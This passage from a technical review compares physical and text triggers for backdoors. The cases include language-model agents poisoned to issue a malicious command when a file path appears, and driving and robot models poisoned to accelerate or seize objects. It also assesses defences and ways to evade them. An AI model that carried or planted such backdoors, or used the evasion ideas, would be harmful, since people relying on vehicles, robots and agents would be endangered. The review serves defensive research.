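The contrast is weaker for triggers based on style or meaning, because the model has to recognise a category of text instead of one exact sequence. The file paths used by Hu and colleagues are an intermediate case, because each contained the name of the AI company Anthropic but otherwise varied. After the first stage of post-training, the backdoor worked for 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned data and 92.0% of those with new paths, so the model had learned the general pattern.

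Words printed on a sign also fall between physical and text triggers. They are a physical trigger because the camera records them with the usual variation in size, angle and light. But a model that can read may recover the same words from very different pictures, which would give the attacker some of the consistency of text.

### Getting the trigger to the model

A physical trigger requires the attacker or an object to be where the sensor can record it. With a text trigger, the attacker has to get the text into the model's input, which is easy if the attacker is the user. Otherwise, the attacker can leave the phrase on a web page or in a file that an agent will read, or choose a phrase that the victim is likely to write anyway.

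Hu and colleagues studied two text triggers, a rare string and file paths. To simulate an attack through outside material, they added the rare string to a message or log extract next to a harmless task. With the file paths, the attacker does nothing after poisoning the data, because the victim's own request contains the trigger. One text backdoor can therefore reach users in many places at once. A laser or a cone affects only nearby vehicles, but it can work on a car that accepts no text from strangers.

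Among both text and physical triggers, some give the attacker more control over timing than others. A user who types a text trigger chooses the moment, while an attacker who leaves it on a web page has to wait until an agent reads the page, and one who relies on file paths has no control over the timing. An attacker can switch on a laser for one passing car, but a sticker works whenever a car's camera captures it.

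The trigger's position in the input may matter less for text than for event cameras, where flashes late in a recording usually failed. Hu and colleagues' rare string succeeded 12.5% of the time when they put it at a random place in the request, compared with 10.5% when they put it inside added material.

### Accidents, records and searches

A rare string is unlikely to appear by chance. Without the trigger, the agents backdoored by Hu and colleagues produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The file-path trigger, however, is meant to appear in ordinary work, so Anthropic's own staff could activate it while testing a model, much as people in ordinary hats activated the bandana backdoor in face recognition. A more natural trigger requires less work from the attacker but is more likely to be discovered early.

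Physical and text triggers also leave different records, although these studies did not test how well investigators could use them. If an operator stores every prompt, the log contains an exact copy of a text trigger, and an investigator can search for the same string in other conversations. A car may keep only its model's outputs and not its camera images, in which case an investigator will see the wrong label or decision but not the laser spot that caused it. Even with the images, an investigator may not find a traffic cone suspicious. A file path used as a text trigger can be just as easy to overlook, but if it makes an agent run a strange command, that command is another clue.

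A defender who doesn't know the trigger has a large space to search. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows $200{,}000^3$, or eight million billion, three-token phrases. A three-by-three patch of colour pixels has $256^{27}$, or about $10^{65}$, possible versions, but it can be easier to search because a program can change the pixels gradually and follow the effect on the model's output. A program can't change tokens this way because there is nothing halfway between two of them. Methods that reconstruct image triggers often rely on gradual pixel changes, but a physical trigger also has an unknown shape, position and material, so searching for a small patch may miss it.

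Searching the training data may not reveal the trigger either. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that taught a language model to respond to a phrase that never appeared in the training text.

Success rates for the two kinds of trigger are also hard to compare. A traffic-sign backdoor succeeds when the model gives one particular label. Depending on the study, a text backdoor succeeds when the model produces gibberish, changes language, answers a harmful request or issues a dangerous command, and sometimes another model judges the result. Allowing 32 attempts raises the measured success rate of a language-model backdoor, just as allowing three did in the face-recognition experiments with flickering lamps.

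### BadVLMDriver: a balloon that makes a car accelerate

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, describe BadVLMDriver, an attack on vision-language models that advise a self-driving car. The car gives the model a camera picture and a question about what to do, and ordinary planning software turns the written answer into steering, acceleration and braking. The trigger is an everyday object in the picture. A football, for example, could make the model advise the car to accelerate towards children playing with it.

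The attacker trains the model and supplies it finished. A text-guided image editor adds the object to street pictures. The unmodified model describes a sensible action for each edited picture, and another language model replaces that action with "accelerate suddenly" or "brake suddenly" while keeping the rest of the answer.

Each edited picture has a partner, the original picture with the model's normal answer. Training minimises:

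$$-\alpha\sum_{\text{edited}}\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x},q)-(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{original}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x,q)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ and $x$ are the edited and original pictures, $q$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ and $y$ are the two answers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Training on pairs makes the object the clearest difference between pictures that should get normal advice and pictures that should get dangerous advice. When Ni and colleagues left out the original pictures, the model gave the dangerous advice for at least 96% of pictures without the object. When they used one fixed answer instead of rewriting each answer separately, the rate was 35 to 83%.

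They used 3,000 pairs from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and tested the models on 1,000 other pictures. In each cell below, the first percentage is the attack success rate and the second is the share of unedited pictures for which the model gave the dangerous advice.

| Model and action | Traffic cone | Balloon | Football | Rose | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, brake | 89.3 / 3.7 | 80.4 / 0.3 | 70.5 / 1.1 | 67.6 / 1.9 | 65.3 / 0.9 |
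| LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | 87.6 / 1.6 | 89.5 / 1.1 | 65.2 / 0.5 | 70.1 / 1.8 | 57.8 / 2.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, brake | 74.2 / 2.4 | 71.0 / 2.9 | 67.4 / 3.5 | 57.1 / 2.6 | 65.2 / 2.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, accelerate | 66.8 / 0.0 | 78.7 / 0.0 | 66.4 / 0.2 | 60.7 / 0.3 | 64.7 / 0.0 |

The same editing program prepared the training and test pictures, so the models may have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as the objects. Ni and colleagues therefore also used real photographs, some their own and some from the internet. LLaVA-1.5 generated advice to accelerate suddenly for 92 of 100 photographs of people with balloons. This shows that real balloons in photographs can activate the backdoor, but the test did not involve a vehicle.

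They report the 92% alongside a false activation rate of 0.3%, but their main results give 1.1% for the same model, object and action. Even the lower rate could be a problem for the attacker. If the car asked for advice once a second, it would get a false instruction to accelerate about every five and a half minutes at 0.3%, or every 90 seconds at 1.1%. These errors might come in clusters, and the planning software might reject them, but they could easily alert a developer during road tests.

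FIGhost later applied glowing ink to similar models. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when the picture contains particular graffiti and the text contains a particular mix of languages. Requiring both should reduce accidental activation, but the attacker must control the scene and the text at the same time.

### Objects and phrases as triggers for robots

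A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs a robot's movements. In the main studies, which use robot arms, the model outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, divides the triggers for these models into tokens, pixels, physical objects and states.

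Early attacks only stopped the robot from completing its task. *BadVLA* (2025) uses objects such as a mug or a red stick to send a simulated arm off course. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack that aims for a specific action. The robot ignores its instruction, picks up the trigger object and puts it somewhere the attacker chose.

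The GoBA attacker only supplies data. People operated a simulated arm to record the poisoned demonstrations, which made up 10% of the total, or five or six for every 50 clean ones. The main trigger was a box with a toxic-material label. Across four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on the π0 model and 58.4% on OpenVLA, with little or no loss of normal performance. On OpenVLA, the original task failed almost every time the box was present. In most failed attacks, the arm reached for the box but did not complete the movement.

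Zhou and colleagues found similar success rates for models trained with a small, medium or large biscuit packet, and conclude that the trigger's size has surprisingly little effect. But in their further tests, a backdoor generally worked only with a packet of the size used in training, except that one trained on a large packet also responded to the standard one. Moving the camera closer or farther away would change the packet's apparent size, so the attack might fail on a robot with a different camera position, though Zhou and colleagues did not test a real robot.

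In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly comparing text and object triggers. In simulation, they poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, using a popcorn container, the word "magic" between asterisks, or both as the trigger. The robot had to carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. The table gives average success rates in per cent over four sets of tasks.

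| Model | Object | Word | Object and word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.4 | 86.4 | 75.4 |
| SpatialVLA | 46.8 | 58.7 | 51.6 |
| π0-fast | 41.5 | 55.0 | 48.2 |

The word trigger did best on all three models. Much of its lead on OpenVLA came from one set of tasks, where it succeeded every time and the object trigger succeeded only 5.3% of the time. Without that set, the gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to about 16. All the tasks in that set use the same objects in the same layout, so the model has to rely on the instruction to distinguish them. This may explain why adding an object had so little effect.

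*FlowHijack* (2026) suggests the opposite, that these models depend mainly on vision and respond weakly to subtle changes in the text. The findings may be compatible, because the word "magic" in asterisks is not a subtle change. FlowHijack uses the state of an object as its trigger, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. Such a state is harder to notice than a strange new object, but it also occurs in ordinary kitchens. *StepTrigger* uses a legged robot's contact state rather than an image or text.

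Other recent work tries to make object triggers more reliable. *BEAT* (Zhan et al., 2026) says they are hard to plant because their appearance changes with viewpoint and lighting. It reports success rates of up to 80% for agents that plan several steps from what they see. An additional training method improved activation by up to 39% when there were few poisoned examples. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that uses a simulation to adjust the object's surface, size and position, then poisons only 1% of the data.

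Li and colleagues also tested a real robot arm controlled by π0-fast. With a blue cube in view and the trigger word in the instruction, the arm carried out the attacker's sequence 50% of the time, not far below its 60% success rate on normal tasks without the trigger. An older attack, TabVLA, which makes the gripper open, worked only 20% of the time with the cube alone. In simulation, a red dot drawn on the image triggered the attack 94% of the time on the same model.

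The drop from 94% to 20% fits the idea that a real object is a less reliable trigger than a mark that is identical in every image, although the tasks and the trigger also changed. The 50% result doesn't show how well a physical trigger works alone, because the model also received an exact word. Li and colleagues did not report results for their own attack on the real arm with only the cube or only the word, which would have shown how much each contributed.

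## Detecting and removing physical backdoors, 2018 to 2026

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in each input as it arrives. The best-known methods date from 2018 and 2019, when most triggers were small digital patches, and each relies on an assumption about how a backdoor behaves. Physical triggers often break these assumptions, but most of the tests were run by the researchers who designed the attacks. They usually used their own implementations of other people's defences, and they had an interest in showing that their attack survived.

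### Searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse examines a finished model. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every picture:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ is a clean picture and $y$ is the label being checked. $\Delta$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ determines how much of the pattern replaces the picture at each pixel. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large masks. Making a clean model classify every sign as "stop and yield" should require a large change, but a few pixels may be enough if the model has a sticker backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore flags any label with an unusually small mask.

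Xu and colleagues found almost the opposite with their laser backdoor. Of the labels they had not attacked, 95% needed a smaller change than the target label. They attribute this to the size of the spot. The most effective spots did cover a much larger share of the picture than the nine-pixel square in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The green ink patches in FRBAT should cause a similar problem. A backdoor that responds to many shapes and positions gives the search more patterns to find, but none of them has to be small.

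Event recordings are harder to search because a trigger can also vary over time. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* reports that Neural Cleanse flagged every clean model for CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101 but missed every backdoored gesture model. In *T-Backdoor*, Neural Cleanse mostly worked on N-MNIST but missed two of four attacks on CIFAR10-DVS and all four on N-Caltech101. The two detections on CIFAR10-DVS are hard to interpret without results for clean models, because the other study's version flagged every clean model for that dataset.

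### When poisoned pictures are the majority

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data. Both use the list of numbers that a trained network produces for each picture in one of its last layers. Activation clustering divides the pictures under each label into two groups and usually treats an unusually small group as suspicious. Spectral signatures gives each picture a score:

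$$s_i=\big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the network's list of numbers for picture $i$, $\mu$ is the average list for that label, and $v$ is the direction in which the lists vary most. The defender removes the pictures with the highest scores, assuming that poisoned pictures are far from the average.

In the laser study, activation clustering caught only 10% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 29% of the clean ones. This is worse than chance, since flagging 29% of all pictures at random would catch about 29% of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures caught only 8%, about 64 of the 806 poisoned pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest that activation clustering failed because clean signs and signs with laser spots activate many of the same units.

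The number of poisoned pictures could also explain both failures. The clean training set averaged about 244 pictures per type of sign. If "stop and yield" had about that many clean pictures, the 806 poisoned ones made up about 77% of the pictures with that label. The genuine pictures would then be the smaller group, and the label's average would be closer to the poisoned pictures. Both methods could therefore separate the two groups correctly but flag the genuine pictures.

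The face-recognition study by Wenger and colleagues may have had the same problem. They tested four defences, including these two, and none reliably stopped the physical backdoors. If 25% of the training pictures are poisoned and the clean ones are divided equally among ten people, poisoned pictures again make up about 77% of those labelled as the target. These results are therefore weak evidence that physical triggers are inherently hard to separate from clean data. A fairer test would use fewer poisoned pictures than clean ones under the target label.

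Neither method can help a buyer who receives only a finished model and has no poisoned pictures to inspect. *FIGhost* assumes this situation and claims to bypass mainstream defences.

### Blending or masking the picture

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each new picture with $N$ clean ones and measures how much the model's predictions vary:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

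Here $p_{n,c}$ is the probability the model gives to label $c$ for the $n$-th blend. An ordinary stop sign blended with other pictures should make the model uncertain, so $H$ is high. If a trigger still dominates the blends, the model keeps giving the target label with confidence, and $H$ is close to zero.

Xu and colleagues found that STRIP missed 63% of the pictures with laser spots when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean pictures. They think this is because real spots vary so much. STRIP's blending also makes a spot fainter, which probably weakens the backdoor's response.

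*T-Backdoor* reports that STRIP easily detected a fixed square in event-camera recordings but could not reliably detect changes in timing. STRIP blends two recordings, which leaves a square visible but mixes the altered timing of one recording with the normal timing of the other.

The laser study also tested a defence that searched for areas matching the laser spot's known colour and shape, then filled them in from the surrounding pixels. The attack still succeeded more than 48% of the time, because steep angles and difficult light had changed many spots too much for the software to detect. The software also misidentified parts of ordinary signs as laser spots, which reduced normal accuracy by 14%. This is a poor result for a defender who already knows what the trigger looks like. The search might be more useful as a warning that makes the car check the sign again, since a false alarm would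 then leave the image unchanged.

### Removing quiet units

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor uses units that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the model, removes the least active units (usually from the last convolutional layer), and retrains the rest on clean data. Gu and colleagues had found units in their sign classifier that activated only when the sticker was present, so the assumption is reasonable for some physical triggers. It may not hold for a laser spot, because a sign classifier already needs units that respond to coloured circles. The laser study did not test fine-pruning.

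Riaño and colleagues tested pruning followed by retraining on their event-camera backdoors. They removed 80% of the units in the last convolutional layer, then retrained the network for a tenth of the original number of passes through the data. They also tested each step separately. The table shows the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent, for simulated flashes that filled the view. In the strobed versions, clean frames separated the flashes.

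| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Pruning only | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, six frames | 100 / 90 | 100 / 48 | 47 / 86 | 15 / 87 |
| Gestures, three strobed frames | 90 / 88 | 56 / 36 | 24 / 89 | 8 / 88 |
| N-MNIST, six frames | 100 / 99 | 70 / 89 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 |
| N-MNIST, three strobed frames | 100 / 99 | 69 / 87 | 100 / 99 | 61 / 99 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, six frames | 96 / 63 | 100 / 11 | 95 / 62 | 95 / 63 |
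| CIFAR10-DVS, three strobed frames | 96 / 64 | 100 / 12 | 96 / 62 | 92 / 64 |

Fine-pruning worked well on the gesture models. The remaining 8% for strobed flashes is about what random guessing among 11 gestures would produce. Strobed flashes are also the version most like the trigger the researchers reproduced with a torch and a laser pointer, so fine-pruning might have stopped their physical attack too, but they did not run the defences on the real recordings.

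The defence did much worse on the other two datasets. On N-MNIST, the six-frame flash still succeeded 99.95% of the time. Strobed flashes succeeded 61% of the time, but this rate varied by 40 points between training runs. On CIFAR10-DVS, pruning alone reduced accuracy to 11% and left attack success at 100%. Because the dataset has ten classes, these figures suggest that the network gave the target label to almost every recording.

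The defender also needs clean data to retrain the network, so customers who outsource training because they cannot collect a dataset could not easily use this defence. Riaño and colleagues add that an attacker who expects pruning in the last convolutional layer could plant the backdoor in other layers.

### A detector for spiking networks

In October 2025, *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* introduced a detector called TMPBD (Temporal Membrane Potential Backdoor Detection). It needs no recordings, clean or poisoned, but the defender must be able to inspect the model's internal values.

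TMPBD detects backdoors in spiking networks by measuring the charge that builds up in their output units. In a gesture model with a backdoor, the units for the target label had a clearly higher average charge than the others, even on clean recordings. Their firing rates looked normal because a unit can gain extra charge without reaching the threshold to fire. The researchers interpret the extra charge as a sign that the network has learned to respond too strongly to a small pattern.

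The detector generates artificial inputs and adjusts them to favour each label $c$ in turn as strongly as possible:

$$r_c=\max_x\Big[\bar V_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}\bar V_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $\bar V_c(x)$ is the average charge over time in the output units for label $c$. The result $r_c$ measures how far an input can raise that label's charge above its closest rival label's. A backdoored label should have an unusually large $r_c$.

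To decide what counts as unusual, TMPBD fits a gamma distribution (a curve for positive numbers that allows occasional large values) to all the results except the largest, $r_{\max}$. It then calculates:

$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^K$$

$G(r_{\max})$ is the share of the fitted distribution below the largest result, and $K$ is the number of labels. Raising $G(r_{\max})$ to the power $K$ accounts for how the largest of many ordinary values can look extreme. TMPBD flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05. In a model for 11 gestures, a result above 99% of the distribution gives $p\approx0.10$, so the model passes. A result above 99.9% gives $p\approx0.01$, so TMPBD flags both the model and the label that produced the result.

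The researchers tested ten models in each setting. The next table shows the percentage of clean models that TMPBD passed and the percentage of backdoored models in which it identified the correct target label.

| Dataset | Clean models passed | Static square | Moving square | Generated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| N-Caltech101 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 100 |

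The 100% in the paper's abstract refers to the generated noise, which the researchers call the dynamic trigger. Ten models is a small sample. A detector that identified the label in 85% of such models would still get all ten right about one time in five. TMPBD also wrongly flagged four of the 30 clean models. A stricter threshold halved the false alarms on CIFAR10-DVS without missing any attacks, but the researchers needed test results to find that threshold.

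They also tried to evade their own detector by training networks to keep the target label's charge low. Evading detection reduced clean accuracy by 17% and attack success by 96% with one method, and by 27% and 29% with the other. These losses favour the defender, but the test covered only the static square trigger on gesture data.

The paper also describes a way to weaken a backdoor by limiting the signals that pass between early layers. The method needs some clean recordings but no labels. In the gesture test, it used 20 per class, about two-thirds of the test set. The attack success rate for generated noise fell from 100% to 8.4%. It fell to 2.8%, with clean accuracy of 92.1%, when the repaired network was used only for inputs that the original network had given the suspected target label. This combination was less effective against the squares, and the attack still succeeded 19.9% of the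 time with the static square and 38.1% with the moving one.

None of these tests used real light. TMPBD looks for the effects of a small pattern that has a disproportionate influence, but the flashes in Flashy Backdoor fill the whole view for a few frames. A network might need less extra charge to recognise such an obvious trigger, which would make the backdoor harder for TMPBD to detect.

### TMPBD against timing triggers

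*T-Backdoor*, which uses timing changes as its trigger, claims in its abstract to resist seven defences. The seven are TMPBD and six methods for repairing a model. The paper later adds Neural Cleanse and STRIP, bringing the total to nine.

Its results support a narrower claim, since TMPBD detected most of the attacks on CIFAR10-DVS but only three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101. The paper that introduced TMPBD had already warned about N-MNIST. A network can recognise some of the digits from a few pixels, so even a clean model can look as though it has a backdoor. After adjusting the detector for N-MNIST, the researchers reported up to 97% accuracy.

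TMPBD's failure on N-Caltech101 probably has little to do with timing. In the later study, it also missed the static and moving squares on that dataset, although it had flagged 90% of N-Caltech101 models with either trigger in the original TMPBD paper. The later study used a deeper network, SEW ResNet-18, and divided recordings into ten frames, which may have affected the detector more than the trigger did. Testing both timing triggers and squares on the original networks would show whether timing triggers are harder for TMPBD to find.

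The repair methods mostly failed against the timing triggers. After repair, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in 47 of 63 tests, and in 14 of those 47, clean accuracy had also fallen by more than 25 percentage points. One pruning method, however, cut a delay trigger's success rate on N-MNIST from 99.97% to 0.10% and left clean accuracy at 99.1%.

The defenders in these tests had little clean data, with only 100 recordings for the 101 classes in N-Caltech101. It is therefore hard to tell whether the repairs failed because of the trigger or the shortage of data.

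A much simpler check, looking for repeated frames, might catch many of the timing triggers. The delay and speed triggers both repeat frames exactly, which real event data rarely does unless the frames are empty. None of the nine defences checks for such repeats.

The check would miss the jitter trigger, which only swaps frames. *T-Backdoor* reports that jitter changes none of its three measures of how events are distributed. But the paper defines two of those measures as frame-by-frame comparisons of event counts, so swapping a frame of 100 events with one of 200 should change both. The reported lack of change suggests that the calculation ignored frame order, and a check that kept the order might find the swap.

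The paper also suggests that defenders look inside the network. On the two larger datasets, about two-thirds of the pulses differed between a clean recording and the same recording with a timing trigger. This difference could help a defender, but measuring it requires the clean version of each recording, which a defender would not have for a suspicious input.

### Filters, repeated frames and second opinions

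A filter can block a trigger before it reaches the model if the trigger uses signals the system does not need. Filters therefore work better against infrared light and very high tones than against visible lasers or glowing ink, because a camera needs visible light to read signs. A filter that blocks only one laser colour might remove little else, but the attacker could use a laser of a different colour.

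For infrared attacks that get through, the defender can try to detect them in the picture. A detector presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026 had an F1 score of up to 99% on infrared attacks against traffic signs. Those attacks were adversarial examples, not backdoors. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real attacks, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that cause an alarm:

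$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that earns a high F1 score in a test can still raise mostly false alarms on the road, where attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of normal signs. In a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 score is 99%. If one sign in 10,000 is under attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false and the F1 score will be about 2%.

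A test for backdoors would also need different attack images. An infrared pattern can fool a clean model only if it is strong enough to disrupt the model's normal classification of the sign. A backdoored model might respond to a much fainter or smaller mark because it was trained to. Researchers would have to train backdoors to respond to infrared marks, find the weakest marks that activate them, and show that the detector still catches those marks. They would also have to test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works and trains the backdoor to respond to marks below the detection threshold.

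A moving car can check many pictures of the same sign. STRIP caught only 37% of the laser pictures, but if its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of ten laser frames 99% of the time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also flag at least one of ten frames of a normal sign 40% of the time. Requiring several flagged frames would reduce these false alarms. The real benefit of using multiple frames would be smaller, because errors tend to repeat in neighbouring frames.

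Riaño and colleagues measured the entropy of each event-camera frame, which is low when most pixels have the same value. A simulated flash that gives every pixel the same value has zero entropy. They found such frames easy to identify within a single recording, but averaging over the whole dataset hid them. A computer could easily check every frame in the gesture training set, which has fewer than 19,000, although they consider this impractical for large datasets. The program would also need to count events, because empty frames have zero entropy too. An attacker could avoid the check by adding noise to the simulated flashes. The check could also miss real flashes, which contained a mixture of ON and OFF events.

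Comparing a model's output with that of a second model could provide another check. The clean model in the laser experiment never gave the attacker's label, so it would disagree with the backdoored model whenever the attack worked. The two models would need different training data, because the laser attack worked on several architectures, and two models trained on the same poisoned dataset could give the same wrong answer.

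A car could also compare its camera's output with other sensors and stored maps. If the map shows a speed limit sign where the camera system detects "stop and yield", the car could re-examine the sign. It could not simply trust the map, because roadworks and new signs can make maps out of date. The laser, ink and flash studies each tested models that used a single camera, and their success rates do not account for such checks.

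### Controlling the training data

Developers who train their own models can try to remove poisoned examples first. The laser attack's dataset contained 806 pairs of pictures that were almost identical except for a coloured spot and, usually, the label. Software that finds near-duplicates could list the pairs with conflicting labels, even if it wasn't designed to detect lasers. An attacker could avoid this by leaving out the unaltered picture from each pair, probably without weakening the attack much, since thousands of other clean pictures would remain.

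Another easy check is to count the pictures under each label. The attack may have more than quadrupled the number of "stop and yield" signs. A developer who downloaded only the poisoned version would have no original counts for comparison, but might still wonder why an ordinary sign was so common.

Developers could also add their own pictures of likely triggers with the correct labels. Suppose a developer draws coloured spots on 8,000 clean signs and keeps their true labels. With the attacker's 806 pictures included, only about 9% of the spotted pictures would have false labels. If the model cannot distinguish the developer's spots from the attacker's, it should give the attacker's label a probability of about 9% and usually choose the correct one, because cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies.

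Some indirect evidence supports this idea. In *T-Backdoor*, adding correctly labelled triggered recordings from some classes made the trigger work far less often on those classes. Duan and colleagues also found that training on pictures with random laser beams made a model without a backdoor harder to fool. But the developer has to guess the kind of trigger, and a model might learn to distinguish the attacker's spots from the developer's. The laser study did not test this defence.

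Records of where data came from can help a developer trace poisoned examples to a supplier and remove everything else from that source. A digital signature or checksum is less useful because it shows only that the files have not changed since the supplier published them, so a dataset poisoned by the supplier will still pass the check.
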